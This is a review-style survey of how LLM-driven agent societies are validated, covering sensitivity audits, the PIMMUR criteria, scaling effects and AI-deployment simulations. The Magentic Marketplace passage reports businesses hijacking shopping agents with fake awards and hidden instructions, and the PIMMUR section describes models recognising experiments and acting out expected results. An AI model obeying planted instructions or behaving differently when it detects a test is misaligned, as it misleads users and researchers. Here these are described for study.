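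If a design change alters the result, the finding may hold only under some conditions. In the simulated social network where 100 agents discuss AI regulation, Ye and colleagues built three starting networks in which each agent kept the same number of connections. The networks differed in how often those connections linked like-minded agents. The researchers scored agents' preference for replying to and reposting their own side from 0 (no preference) to 1 (complete separation). The final scores for GPT-5.2 were 0.14, 0.25 and 0.29. Interactions within the same side made up 46% of the total in the least clustered network and 54% in the other two. A claim that these agents form echo chambers would hold only for networks that start out somewhat clustered, and real networks also differ in how clustered they are.

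People don't have personas written in bullets or prose, so the format shouldn't affect a simulation of them. But it affected the network when Ye and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the same personas as prose instead of bullets. The agents chose the same type of action 99.7% of the time but picked the same person to reply to or repost only 55% of the time. The 55% figure is somewhat too low because the measure counts two original posts, which have no target, as a disagreement. The score for separation also fell by 0.19, more than the 0.15 gap between the least and most clustered starting networks in the earlier experiment. A researcher studying how networks create echo chambers could therefore mistake an effect of the persona format for an effect of the network.

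The two rounds of experiments also gave different results for some design changes. In the first round, doubling the number of posts in an agent's feed raised GPT-5.2's score from 0.247 to 0.277, while a longer memory window and more active agents made no significant difference. In the second round, feed size changed the score by only 0.001, and the share of active agents did matter. Memory length still made no significant difference with GPT-5.2, but it did with the other three language models. The second round used stricter statistics, but this does not explain why the estimated effect of feed size nearly vanished. Because an audit is itself a simulation study, its results also need to be replicated.

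Some wording changes fall between the two kinds. Describing the same game as a choice between fair cooperation and exploitation made GPT-5.2 cooperate more often, and people may also respond to a moral description. Whether the model's response is a fault depends on how people react to the same words, which only an experiment with people can show.

When simulated agents represent deployed AI systems, their sensitivity to prompt layout is a finding about those systems. If a company rewrites its trading agent's instructions as a list and the agent becomes much less cooperative, the change will affect the company's trading partners. A simulation of that market should therefore include the range of prompt layouts that companies use.

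### Behaviour that no setting can produce

A simulation may fit the data badly because its settings are poor or because the model is missing a component. Zhao, Li and Shirado (2026), in *Model Capacity Frontier*, propose a way to tell these causes apart. They try many settings of a model and keep those that no other setting beats on every measure. These settings mark the limit of what the model can achieve, so if they are still far from the data, more tuning is unlikely to help.

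They tested this on footage they shot in 2025 and 2026 of about 12,300 people leaving a university graduation ceremony in a football stadium. Their simulations had to match how many people were in one part of the stadium over time, where they stood and which way they walked. The direction error is 0 for a perfect match, 1 when simulated people walk at right angles to the real crowd, and 2 when they walk in the opposite direction.

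In the first model, a conventional one, each person waits for a random time and walks to the nearest exit. Across 512 settings, the direction error never fell below 1.15. Changing the walking speed or delay could not correct this, because each person's seat determined their exit, whereas many real families walked towards the field and to exits further away.

Zhao and colleagues then let a language model choose each agent's destination and let families exchange messages. The best direction error fell to 0.82, but the other two measures got worse in most of the 16 settings they compared. The old model had kept people in the area because crowds got stuck at the nearest exits, whereas real families stayed to meet graduates and take photographs. Once the agents spread out over more exits, the jam disappeared and the stadium emptied even faster.

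The agents could wait but had no way to gather somewhere as a family, so the researchers added that option. The error in the number of people then fell in all 16 settings, although some of the gain in direction was lost. The language model and its configuration were unchanged, and the difference came from the list of actions available to agents. The same limit applies to the simulated social network, where agents choose from four actions and no prompt can make them leave the platform in protest if leaving is not one of them.

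Even the best result is only slightly better than walking at right angles to the real crowd, since its direction error of 0.82 corresponds to an average angle of about 80 degrees. Zhao and colleagues ran each setting of the language-model versions only once, and they developed all three versions on the same two ceremonies. They plan to test the final version on the 2027 ceremony, which will be a proper validation.

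### What happens when the number of agents grows

Builders of agent societies often develop a simulation with a few hundred agents and then enlarge it. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Predicting the Scale Limits of Social Mechanisms in Agent Societies*, examined what this does to social mechanisms such as gossip. In their simplest case, the effect of a mechanism is

effect = share of decisions it reaches × change in each decision it reaches

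In one simulation with fixed rules, agents decided whether to give to a partner, and any agent who was cheated told four others chosen at random. As the population grew from 10 to 1,000, the share of decisions in which the agent had heard about its partner fell from 75% to 1.3%. If hearing that a partner cheated lowers giving by 50 points, the average effect falls from about 38 points to less than one, even though each agent reacts to the news as before. When Wu and Xiao replaced the gossip with a public record, agents had heard about their partner in about 93% of decisions at every population size, and the average effect hardly changed.

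They also derived a rule that gossip fails at a critical population proportional to the number of people each report reaches multiplied by how long the report lasts. The rule failed its first test because agents could remember only twenty reports, and new ones pushed out the old. It held closely in a second test, after they removed the limit and changed how they measured failure.

The same thing happened at a much smaller scale with agents driven by language models. In a group of eight that included one agent scripted to cheat, gossip led to ten punishments. In a group of 64, gossip did not reach any of 945 decisions. A council could therefore get the wrong answer if it tested a neighbourhood reporting scheme on a small simulated street and applied the result to a city, or the reverse.

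Wording mattered here too. When the prompt gave the number of people who had complained about a partner, the agents' reactions did not detectably depend on the stated group size. When it also gave the percentage, agents running on two language models reacted differently in large and small groups. The wordings were not otherwise identical, so the comparison is only suggestive. Audits that use a commercial language model face a separate problem, because the model's behavior can change under the same name. With no information about the partner, the rate of giving rose from about 60% to 93% within days. The direction of an effect was usually more stable than the rate of giving. An audit therefore applies to one version of a model on the dates when the researchers ran it.

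### An error that every agent shares

Adding agents is a good remedy for one kind of error. Suppose each agent's answer differs from the truth by a shared error b, plus an individual error that varies from agent to agent with a standard deviation of s. If the individual errors are independent, the average answer of n agents has an expected squared error of

b² + s²/n

The second term shrinks as n grows, but the first does not change. Suppose 45% of residents support a parking charge, but the language model makes each agent support it with a probability of 52%. With 100 agents, a typical 95% interval runs from 42% to 62% and contains the true figure. With 10,000 agents, it runs from 51% to 53% and excludes the true figure. The larger simulation gives the council more confidence in the wrong number. The simulated Korean election went wrong in the same way.

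Repeating the run a thousand times has the same effect, because every run uses the same language model and prompt. Richer biographies do not necessarily help either, as the American election simulations showed. Conversation can make matters worse, because if agents react to one another's mistakes, their errors are no longer independent and adding agents removes less of the error.

Switching between language models is a better test, because it can reveal an error specific to one of them. If two models disagree, at least one is wrong, but both may still be wrong when they agree, since companies train their models on much of the same text. The ISGLUTI teams faced this problem with urban models that relied on the same gravity formula.

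An error that all agents share sometimes cancels out in a comparison. If agents overstate support by 7 points both with and without a discount for residents, the error doesn't affect the estimated effect of the discount, which is a reason to trust comparisons more than levels. But agents can also share an error in how they respond to a change, and then the estimated policy effect is wrong. Park and colleagues' agents overstated the effects of experiments, and adding more agents would not have reduced that error.

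Only data from outside the simulation can reveal an error that all the agents and all the language models share. Bayesian melding uses such data to estimate a simulation model's remaining error, and a team could do the same for an agent society by comparing it with past surveys or records. Correcting for this error works as long as the error stays the same, which is a strong assumption for a new policy or a new version of the language model.

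### The objection that every method is sensitive

Urban models depend on their inputs, conventional agent-based models depend on their starting conditions, and studies of people depend on who takes part and how the questions are worded, so some researchers may find this criticism unfair to agent societies. Ye and colleagues accept that other methods are sensitive too, but reply that other fields have developed routines for dealing with it. Machine-learning researchers test on held-out data, and social scientists sometimes repeat an analysis under every reasonable set of choices to see how often the conclusion holds. Simulations with language models need their own routines because their inputs are texts with countless possible variants, and nobody can tell from reading two versions which will change the result.

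The reply is sound, and the effect sizes strengthen it. Pradhan and Kockelman raised and lowered a city's growth rate by half, and the spread of each region-wide result stayed within about 10% of its average. When Ye and colleagues changed a persona from a paragraph to a list, agents went from cooperating nearly always to cooperating less than a quarter of the time. These outcomes are too different to compare strictly, but planners know that growth forecasts are uncertain, whereas hardly anyone would think to report a persona's layout.

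A more practical objection is that testing every combination of changes would take too many runs. The taxonomy that Ye and colleagues propose has eight types of design change and five types of wording change. With three versions of each, there would be about 1.6 million combinations, before any repeats. Changing one feature at a time takes only 27 versions, or 810 runs at 30 runs each, but it misses cases in which two features matter only together. Ye and colleagues suggest matching the audit to the strength of the claim and starting with the features most likely to produce the result by accident. For a claim about cooperation, these are the persona and the description of the game. They also ask researchers to list what they did not test, so that other teams can test it.

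## Reviews of published simulation studies

Researchers have reviewed published studies to count how many report any test of their models, first for land-change models and more recently for agent societies. These counts show which checks a field tends to skip, but they are weaker evidence about any one model, since modellers may run checks they don't publish.

### Missing tests in land-change modelling

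*A review of current calibration and validation practices in land-change modeling* (Van Vliet et al., 2016) found that 31% of recent applications of land-change models reported no validation. In the rest, modellers mostly checked whether change happened in the right places. Few checked its pattern, such as whether new housing formed compact towns or spread along roads. A model that puts a new village two kilometres from its real site gets the location wrong, but it may still correctly predict how scattered a county's housing will be, which an official needs to know to estimate the cost of sewers.

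Two years earlier, *The transparency, reliability and utility of tropical rainforest land-use and land-cover change* (Rosa, Ahmed and Ewers) examined 48 models of deforestation in the Amazon, the Congo basin and South-East Asia. Fifteen of them, also 31%, had no clear validation. Some papers named no method, some compared maps only by eye, and some argued that the modelling approach had already been validated elsewhere. Modellers checked another 27 against a single year of data, which in several cases came from the calibration period, and only six against data from two or more dates.

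Nineteen of the 48 models lacked at least one piece of information needed to reproduce the results. Rosa and colleagues also asked the modellers for their predicted maps, writing up to three times, and received 25 sets. Newer papers were no easier to check. The team obtained predictions for five of the 12 published after 2010.

The team itself could test only three of the 21 models for the Brazilian Amazon, because the others had no usable predictions for years that had already passed. These three covered five scenarios. They correctly predicted between 1% and 10% of the cells that people had cleared by 2010. Counting predictions that missed by one cell raised some of these scores to between 32% and 42%. Nearly all the clearing was within 50 cells of a prediction, but that is 50 kilometres in a model with one-kilometre cells.

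Rosa and colleagues noticed that whenever a paper offered several scenarios, the one with the most deforestation scored best on their measure. The measure divides correctly predicted deforestation by the deforestation that occurred, so a model that predicted the loss of the entire forest would score 100%. Pontius's figure of merit avoids this problem by also counting false alarms.

### Why practice changed slowly

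*Assessing the quality of land system models* (Brown, Millington and Rounsevell, 2023) tries to explain why repeated calls for better testing had so little effect. An earlier review by Brown and other colleagues had found no validation for 55% of models that represent the behaviour of people such as farmers. Any validation was usually one comparison with data, often the same data used for calibration. Brown and colleagues call this "valibration". For example, a modeller runs the model to 2020, compares it with the census, adjusts the parameters until the match is good, and then reports the match as validation.

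One of their explanations is that the word "valid" suggests a test with a yes-or-no answer, although the same model can be adequate for one use and useless for another. Another is the lack of good data. Satellite images show land cover, but few datasets record why a farmer sold the land. Incentives matter too. Replicating another team's model takes a lot of work and earns little credit, so hardly anyone does it. Funders and users often prefer answers that seem certain, which rewards modellers who leave out their doubts.

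Even good documentation of a model may go unused. Many modellers describe their work in a standard format called ODD, which sets out a model's purpose, parts and steps. Brown and colleagues used it for their land-use model, CRAFTY, but know of nobody who has used that description to understand or evaluate the model.

They propose a checklist with three tiers. The essential tier includes stating the model's purpose, testing the code, explaining the calibration, and measuring how much the results depend on parameters and random draws. They put comparison with independent data in the second tier, which covers checks they expect but do not consider essential. They argue that a sound model may fail to match data from another region or decade, where land use may differ, and that modellers use many of these models to explore futures that no past data cover.

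That ranking suits a model for exploring scenarios, but a council forecasting how many school places it will need next year should treat the comparison as essential. Brown and colleagues also warn that strict evaluation could do harm if it concentrated research on a few established models and ended work on promising alternatives. That is a good reason to keep funding a model that scores poorly, but it doesn't justify basing a decision on the model.

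### Believable agents

*Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling* (2025), by Larooij and Törnberg, is an early review of validation in agent societies. They found 35 papers, up to March 2025, in which several interacting LLM agents represented people. The main evidence was entirely subjective in 22 papers, and 15 of those offered no other evidence. Twelve papers relied mainly on comparison with data from real people, and another four used such data as supporting evidence, so fewer than half used human data.

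The two main forms of subjective evidence were ratings of how believable the agents were, given by researchers, crud-workers or another language model, and researchers' observations that a familiar pattern, such as an echo chamber, had appeared. A judge who reads one simulated conversation at a time may find it convincing, but comparing simulated conversations directly with real ones tends to show that agents write longer, more polite and more articulate replies than people do.

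Larooij and Törnberg's sharpest criticism is of the stronger studies, which did use human data. Many of these simulated a social platform to test its feed or rules, but validated the style of the posts. A simulated user can write exactly like a real one and still react to different posts. Unless the feed sorts posts by style, a match in style is no evidence of what a new feed would do. A useful test would compare who responds to whom, and when, in the simulation and on the real platform.

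They also found that none of the studies had done the sensitivity analysis needed to judge reliability, and that most relied on a single run. The sample was small, and many of the papers were first demonstrations of an idea, which shouldn't be expected to meet the standard for policy advice. The field is also much larger now.

### Six criteria for a simulated society

The September 2026 version of *The PIMMUR Principles* is the largest review so far. It covers 576 studies from 350 papers, published between December 2022 and May 2026 and found by searching four databases. Its six criteria, whose initials spell PIMMUR, came from a pilot review of 39 papers.

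- *Profile* requires agents with different backgrounds or characters. Example of a failure: 100 copies of one language model that differ only in name.
- *Interaction* requires agents to respond to what other agents do. Example of a failure: the program tells a single agent that ten others chose option A and asks for its choice.
- *Memory* requires agents to carry something over from earlier rounds. Example of a failure: each agent rewords a rumour, passes it on and retains nothing.
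- *Minimal control* requires a prompt that does not dictate the result. Example of a failure: a study of how people come to believe fake news instructs the agents to show confirmation bias, the tendency to trust whatever fits existing beliefs.
- *Unawareness* requires that agents cannot tell which experiment they are in. Example of a failure: a prompt sets out the standard payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma.
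- *Realism* requires comparison with data on real people. Example of a failure: researchers check a simulated friendship network only against a mathematical formula for how networks grow.

Only 14 studies, or 2.4%, met all six criteria, and 91.1% failed at least one. The remaining studies had no recorded failures but left out information that the auditors needed. The table shows the percentage of studies that met each criterion, among those with enough detail to judge.

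| Criterion | All studies (576) | Strategic games (104) | Markets and prices (33) | Evacuation and crises (16) | Open-ended societies (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | 85.4 | 80.2 | 96.3 | 100 | 100 |
| Interaction | 92.6 | 92.3 | 100 | 93.3 | 100 |
| Memory | 83.5 | 86.8 | 95.7 | 88.9 | 100 |
| Minimal control | 46.7 | 45.7 | 36.7 | 63.6 | 37.5 |
| Unawareness | 37.7 | 17.3 | 36.7 | 27.3 | 87.5 |
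| Realism | 36.1 | 32.3 | 39.4 | 62.5 | 0 |

The 2.4% sounds worse than it is, because it counts only studies that meet all six criteria. If the criteria were unrelated, the rates in the first column would leave about 4% of studies meeting all of them. The rates for single criteria are more informative. Most researchers now build agents that differ from one another, talk and remember, but about half write prompts that push agents towards the expected result, and nearly two-thirds make no comparison with real people. The last figure is close to what Larooij and Törnberg found in their much smaller sample. None of the ten open-ended societies, in which researchers let agents interact to see what develops, met the realism criterion.

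### Rerunning five studies without the flaws

A flawed design can still produce a correct result, so the auditors reran five published experiments with the flaws repaired. The first simulated the spread of fake news. Thirty agents with different ages and personalities each talked to three others per round for 20 rounds, then decided whether to believe a story that two of them had believed from the start. The original prompt stated that people show confirmation bias and told the agents to do the same. On average, 56% of agents believed the story at the end with that instruction and 33% without it, a gap of 23 points (95% confidence interval about 12 to 35). When the auditors reworded the prompts, the gap was 16 points.

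The instruction was clearly responsible for much of the result. The sample was modest, though, with 18 runs in each condition from only six news stories, and a third of the agents still came to believe the stories. It is also unclear which version is closer to human behaviour, because the test compared the two simulations only with each other. Without the instruction, agents rejected a false claim about hurricanes at the equator by citing geography they had learned in training, and nearly all the runs on scientific misinformation ended in universal disbelief within five rounds. Many people don't know that hurricanes rarely form there, so the instruction may have been a crude correction for agents that know too much.

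In the second experiment, three agents formed opinions of one another. According to the psychologist Fritz Heider's theory of social balance, some combinations of opinions are unstable. If Ana is friends with both Ben and Cleo, who are enemies, the theory predicts pressure to change until, for example, Ana sides with one of them. The original program told each agent how the others felt and asked whether its new opinion of a given agent would be positive or negative. About 61% of the simulations ended in balance. The agents often cited Heider's theory in their reasoning, so some of them were applying a theory they already knew.

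The auditors then gave the agents personalities, hid the list of friends and enemies, and had them work out the relationships from conversation. Balance fell to 34%. Agents who befriended two enemies typically remarked on the awkwardness and kept both friends. When the auditors tested each repair separately, adding conversation made almost no difference, varied personalities lowered balance by 14 points, and hiding the set-up lowered it by 26.

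The auditors attribute the 26 points to the agents' awareness of the experiment, but concealing the set-up also removed information. An agent that has to guess who dislikes whom will find it harder to take sides, whether or not it knows Heider's theory. The full redesign also replaced the yes-or-no question with a program that scored the tone of written opinions, which may classify some relationships differently. Balance did not vanish, contrary to the auditors' claim. The six one-way opinions could each start positive or negative, giving 64 starting arrangements. If friendship and enmity have to be mutual, only five of these, or 8%, are balanced. The agents still ended up in balance more than four times as often as that.

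Two more results weakened when the setup changed. In a study where agents passed a message along a chain, the original prompt asked them to be as accurate as possible, and messages drifted faster without that request. In a study of herd behaviour, the odds that agents abandoned their own answers were about 1.5 times as high when they read a tally of other opinions as when they heard those opinions in conversation.

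The fifth result was replicated, even though the original design had violated three of the six criteria. In the original experiment, agents joined a network one at a time and chose friends from a list showing how many friends each member had. A few agents ended up with very many friends, as on real social networks. The auditors hid the numbers and had each newcomer chat with every member before choosing. The same pattern appeared, and the two versions were statistically indistinguishable, although the new one had 300 agents instead of 2,500 because the chats were expensive.

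The auditors chose to rerun five experiments that had published their code, claimed to resemble human behaviour, and violated minimal control or unawareness. Four of the five results weakened, but because the experiments were selected this way, that proportion can't be used to estimate how many of the 576 studies are wrong. The reruns show that such flaws can create a result, but a particular study must be rerun to establish whether they did so there.

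### Agents that recognise the experiment

To measure unawareness, the auditors gave each study's instructions to six recent language models, told them to forget the instructions, and asked them to name the phenomenon the researcher was studying. On average, the models identified the experiment 65.2% of the time. Bargaining games were the easiest to identify, and no study of them passed. In the pilot review, which used models from 2024 and 2025, the rate was 50.8%.

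Newer models have trained on more text and are better at inferring a study's purpose from a few clues. A prompt that lists payoffs, or asks whether an opinion will turn positive or negative, is enough. An agent in an invented town can recognise a study of bank runs and act out a panic because panic is the expected result. This differs from ordinary training-data leakage, in which a model has learned the outcome of a particular event. Human subjects can also respond to what they think a study is testing. The auditors cite a 1959 hypnosis study by the psychologist Martin Orne, in which the effect appeared only among subjects who could state the experimenter's hypothesis.

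The rise from 50.8% to 65.2% is less reliable than it looks. The earlier models were tested on prompts from 39 papers and the newer ones on prompts from 576 studies, so differences between the studies may explain part of the rise. Some of the newer models may also have been trained on the audited papers, including their prompts, which was impossible for the models that originally ran the simulations. Testing both generations on the same unpublished prompts would show how much the problem has grown.

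It is also easier for a model to recognise an experiment when asked about it than while taking part in it, and recognition does not determine behaviour. GPT-5.2 almost certainly recognised the Prisoner's Dilemma in both of Ye and colleagues' versions, yet its cooperation collapsed when the persona was presented as a list. When agents recognise an experiment, the result may be a performance, and researchers can check by reading the agents' reasoning, as the auditors did with social balance.

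The auditors offer no way to suppress what a model has learned. They suggest using language models trained only on old text, the same remedy as for ordinary leakage. Several now exist, including Talkie, whose training text ends in 1930. Such a model could help test a general claim about conformity but not simulate a modern city.

### Auditing the audit

Language models did much of the auditing by screening the papers, extracting the design details and judging the prompts. The screening looks reliable, since the models agreed with human reviewers on 97 of 100 sample records. Their judgments about minimal control were much less consistent, as Gemini 3.7 Flash flagged 27% of the prompts for steering agents and GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 72%. The widely quoted 50.6% is the average of six such figures.

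The auditors compared the models with human judgments on 33 simulations, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The six models scored between 0.24 and 0.61, averaging 0.49. They tended to mistake personality traits for steering, where the human experts saw ordinary variety. But the two models that agreed best with the humans, Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8, flagged 45% and 52% of prompts, and human annotators in the pilot review had flagged 51% of papers. "About half" is therefore a fair summary of the literature, though the verdict on any one study could easily be wrong. A three-to-three tie among the models counted as a failure.

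Other coding rules were lenient. A study met the profile criterion if its agents had just one kind of distinguishing feature, such as a role, so a simulation with a "buyer" and a "seller" could pass. Storing past messages word for word counted as memory, although the definition covers only information that agents have absorbed. If a study did not report a feature, the auditors left it out of the calculation for that criterion. They suspect that many of these studies would have failed, and they treat all their pass rates as upper limits.

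A simulation can also meet the criteria and still be wrong. A traffic simulation meets the realism criterion once researchers compare its trips with phone records, even if the comparison shows that the trips are far too long. The criteria are best used to find weaknesses before a study runs, and a planning agency should not treat a perfect score as proof that a simulation is accurate.

Some criteria fit certain purposes badly. Studies score lower on the interaction criterion if they tell agents how many others chose an option, but social platforms display such counts beside every post. Agents in a one-off vote may need no memory of earlier rounds. Studying how a selfish population would respond to a tax requires selfish agents, and the auditors agree that making them selfish is legitimate when selfishness is part of the question. It is a fault, however, to program a behaviour and then report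 that it emerged.

Unawareness and realism can also conflict, because the events with the most data for comparison are also the ones a language model is most likely to recognise. Crisis simulations did well on realism and badly on unawareness, while open-ended societies did the reverse. With 16 and 10 studies, this pattern is only suggestive, but a researcher who simulates a famous evacuation should expect the problem.

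The auditors do not apply their criteria to studies whose agents represent deployed AI systems. A real trading agent may well recognise a Prisoner's Dilemma, and its owner may well tell it to compete, so removing that recognition or instruction would make the simulation less accurate.

### The more hopeful case

Anthis, Liu and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion in 2025 about simulations of human research subjects. They identified five obstacles:

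- too little variety among simulated people
- bias against particular groups
- sycophancy, the tendency to give the answer that seems wanted
- "alienness", meaning that a model can match human answers through quite inhuman processes
- poor performance outside familiar situations

They considered all five tractable and recommended richer context in prompts and further training on social science data. They thought better language models might soon justify using simulations for more than exploratory work.

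The reviews of agent societies do not refute this forecast. Many of the failures came from choices that researchers can easily change, such as including a sentence that tells agents to be biased. Later evidence also supports part of the forecast, since the interviews in Park and colleagues' study closed about half the gap in variety. But the case for the forecast mainly concerned people who answer questions individually, while the PIMMUR reruns concern groups.

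Anthis and colleagues expect progress in AI to make simulations more accurate, while the PIMMUR auditors expect more capable models to be worse subjects because they recognize the experiment. Both could be right. A newer model may represent a pensioner's opinions more faithfully and also be quicker to recognize that the pensioner is in a study of conformity. Researchers who switch to a newer model therefore have to separately measure its accuracy against data from people and how often it recognizes the experiment.

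## Agent societies used to study AI deployment and AI rules

Researchers also use agent societies to study how AI will affect jobs and markets, and how people or AI systems would respond to a new rule. In some of these studies, the agents stand in for workers, citizens or social media users, and researchers must validate them with the same tests they would use for a simulated city. In others, the agents represent the AI systems that companies deploy, and researchers must show that the simulated market or town resembles the one those systems will enter.

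### Jobs exposed to AI

Project Iceberg, by researchers at MIT and Oak Ridge National Laboratory with officials from North Carolina and Utah, has the largest simulated population of these studies. *The Iceberg Index* (Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) describes a model of the US workforce with 151 million workers as agents, each with an occupation, a set of skills and a county. The team also catalogued more than 13,000 AI tools using the same list of skills. The model then simulates how workers and tools interact, so that a state could see how a retraining programme might turn out before paying for it.

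The published results cover only an index of exposure, not that third step. Chopra and colleagues leave the simulation of how firms adopt AI to later work. For each occupation, the index weights skills by their importance and how common they are, and counts a skill as automatable if a language model can perform it with an existing tool. The exposed skills in computing and technology jobs are worth 2.2% of US wages, or about $211 billion. Including administrative, financial and professional work, the figure is 11.7%, or about $1.2 trillion.

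This calculation does not require agents to interact, so an accountant's score does not depend on what employers, colleagues or competitors do. The index is like a map of zoned capacity, which shows how many homes the rules allow in each district but not how many will be built. If AI tools can do a fifth of a nurse's work, all of it paperwork, the index is 20% whether the hospital employs fewer nurses or gives patients more of their time. Chopra and colleagues say that the index does not predict job losses or the pace of adoption.

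The first of two checks used the lists of skills to find pairs of similar occupations, and 85% of the career moves that workers commonly make were between such pairs. This supports the lists, but it isn't evidence about AI, and a looser definition of "similar" would raise the figure.

For the second check, they sorted the states into three groups by exposure in technology jobs, and again by how much people there used Anthropic's Claude. The two sortings agreed for 69% of states. With 13 states in each of the top and bottom groups, random sorting would agree for about 37%, so the agreement is well above chance. But this tests only the 2.2% figure, which covers the jobs where people already use AI most. They did not check the 11.7% figure this way, although it would matter more to a state such as Tennessee, where exposure rises from 1.3% to 11.6% once office work is included.

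It is also unclear whether the 11.7% is too high or too low. Chopra and colleagues call the index a measure of maximum exposure, because it assumes that a skill automated in one occupation is automated in all of them. Elsewhere they call it conservative, because it covers only tools that companies already sell. The team could run a backcast to help settle this, computing the index from the tools of 2022 and checking whether the exposed occupations later lost jobs or pay, compared with a forecast that extended each occupation's earlier trend. Some of the data exist, since Chopra and colleagues cite payroll records in which employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 13% in AI-exposed occupations relative to others.

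### Agents that buy and sell

Agents do interact in Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a simulated market used to study what happens when AI agents represent both customers and businesses. Each customer's assistant agent has a request, such as crispy flautas from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. It searches a directory and messages some of the restaurants. The restaurants' agents answer questions and send order proposals, and the assistant pays for one.

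The researchers score each purchase as

benefit = value × fit − price

where fit is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any of them. They set the value at twice the average price of the items. If flautas cost $11 on average, a customer who pays $10 at a restaurant with everything on the list gains $12, and one who pays $10 at a restaurant without live music loses $10. Because the researchers invented every menu and price, they can calculate the best total the customers could have reached. Urban modellers never have that yardstick.

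The larger market had 100 customers and 300 businesses. When the researchers gave each assistant the three best-matching businesses, the strongest models came close to the highest possible total benefit for customers. They did worse with an ordinary keyword search, although most commercial models still beat an assistant that picked the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes and ignored the other requirements. Raising the number of search results from three to 100 cut the customers' total benefit by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

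The most striking result was that assistants chose the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time and hardly ever chose the third. Bansal and colleagues estimated that answering first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage, though it was 4.5-fold for GPT-4.1 when it hired contractors. Dishonest businesses diverted payments with fake awards and hidden instructions when the assistants used GPT-4o or either of two small open models, but these tactics had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

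Bansal and colleagues ran every experiment five times but compared none of the results with a real market. The businesses were synthetic, and neither side learned from earlier purchases. The researchers suspect that the harm from extra choice comes partly from their design. A company could tell its shopping agent to wait for three offers before paying, which might remove most of the advantage of answering first. The study is a good reason to test whether a shopping agent favors the first offer before releasing it, but a restaurant shouldn't use it to estimate how much a faster reply would earn.

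Trades between agents acting for real owners offer some comparison with Microsoft's results. In Anthropic's Project Deal, people with the stronger model got better prices. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) cites a more controlled sequel, Project Swap, in which the choice of language model affected negotiations more than the instructions did. Both fit Microsoft's finding that the model matters, but neither tests the bias towards the first proposal.

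### Changes to a social media feed

Larooij and Törnberg, whose review criticised the weak validation of simulated societies, built one themselves in *Can We Fix Social Media?* (2025) to test six proposals for making social media less divisive. They created 500 simulated users from the records of respondents to a US election survey. At each of 10,000 steps, the program picked a user, who could write a post about a news headline, repost something or follow someone. The user's feed held five posts from accounts they followed and five popular posts from other accounts.

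Before any intervention, about 92% of the links between users stayed within one political camp, and a tenth of the users had 75% to 80% of the followers. More partisan users had slightly more followers (correlation 0.11). The researchers then changed the platform and ran each version five times.

- Showing outsiders' posts in order of time instead of popularity spread attention more evenly. The most-followed account had 56 followers on average, down from 203. But the link between partisanship and influence became stronger.
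- Favouring posts that showed empathy and reasoning weakened that link and raised the share of links between camps from about 8% to 13%. It also concentrated attention on fewer posts.
- Showing more posts from the other side changed almost nothing.
- Giving less prominence to popular posts made attention somewhat more equal, while hiding follower counts or biographies had little effect on the network.

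One of the five unaltered runs had the same 13% of links between camps, which makes the gain from empathetic posts less certain.

Larooij and Törnberg suggest that the problems come less from the algorithms that rank posts than from the basic architecture of social media, in which people build the network by sharing what provokes them. Their own results weaken this explanation for inequality. Half of the feed in the unaltered version consisted of posts chosen for their popularity, which is a simple ranking algorithm, and removing it sharply reduced the inequality. The explanation is stronger for the separation into political camps, which survived the change.

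The researchers checked the simulation against general patterns known from real platforms, such as echo chambers and a small elite with most of the followers. Two other language models reproduced these patterns in the version without interventions, but the researchers tested the six interventions only on GPT-4o mini. The estimates of policy effects, which a regulator would want most, therefore rest on one small model.

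Real experiments have tested chronological feeds, and Larooij and Törnberg cite findings that such feeds often reduce how much people use a platform. Their simulation could not have shown this because every step produces a post or a repost, so simulated users can't lose interest and log off. Larooij and Törnberg call their findings a starting point for further inquiry. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) describes a use that fits the evidence better, in which researchers compare several possible changes in simulation and then test them on people.

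### Simulated regulators

Other researchers have had language models play the people who make AI rules and those who must follow them. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) uses a game with three roles. A developer can build a safe AI system or cut corners, a regulator can enforce the rules or skip enforcement to save effort, and a user can trust the system or refuse it. The agents were less trusting and less cooperative than the game's mathematical theory predicts, and the results depended on which language model played.

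Such a game can show how one party's incentives affect another's. If regulators gain nothing from catching unsafe products, developers have little reason to spend money on safety, and cautious users stay away. But the researchers choose the payoffs, and a comparison with theory provides little evidence about an actual regulator. The PIMMUR audit found that language models easily recognise games of this kind, so the agents may reproduce textbook behaviour.

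The content of the prompt also affects how a simulated official acts. In *AI Agents as Policymakers in Simulated Epidemics* (Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan, 2026), GPT-5 nano played the mayor of a city of one million people during an epidemic. Every week for a simulated year, the mayor received the number of cases and set the level of business restrictions, and a standard disease model calculated the consequences. In the simpler of two versions of the epidemic, adding one paragraph about how epidemics grow and subside cut the year's cases by about a third. Averaging the decisions of ten mayors without that paragraph increased cases by about a third, while averaging ten mayors who had it roughly halved them. These results are averages over ten runs each. A simulated AI regulator would presumably depend on its briefing in the same way, so if a study finds that regulators act too slowly, the cause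 may be only an omission in its prompt.

*Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) describes *PolicyCast*, a collection of 1,260 real AI policies and 711 expert analyses. The agents receive only evidence from before each decision, and the program scores their predictions of whether the policy passed, whom it would affect and whether it would help or harm them.

The score for predicting whether a rule passes uses recorded outcomes, which is rare in this field. However, it measures political foresight, and a rule that passes easily may still change nothing. Some of the reference answers about effects come from expert analyses, so a high score there means agreement with experts. Later evidence is kept out of the prompt, but it may still be in the model's training data. Publishing a forecast before the vote, as can be done for elections, rules out this problem. *Informing AI Policy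 Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) recommends such simulations only for early planning and as support for the people who decide.

### Agents that deliberate for people

An agent can also speak for one real person instead of imitating a population. Researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago propose this so that people can contribute to more policy discussions than they have time to attend. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), an agent interviews a person about an AI safety topic and then argues for that person in a discussion with other agents. Another agent drafts the policy and revises it after each round.

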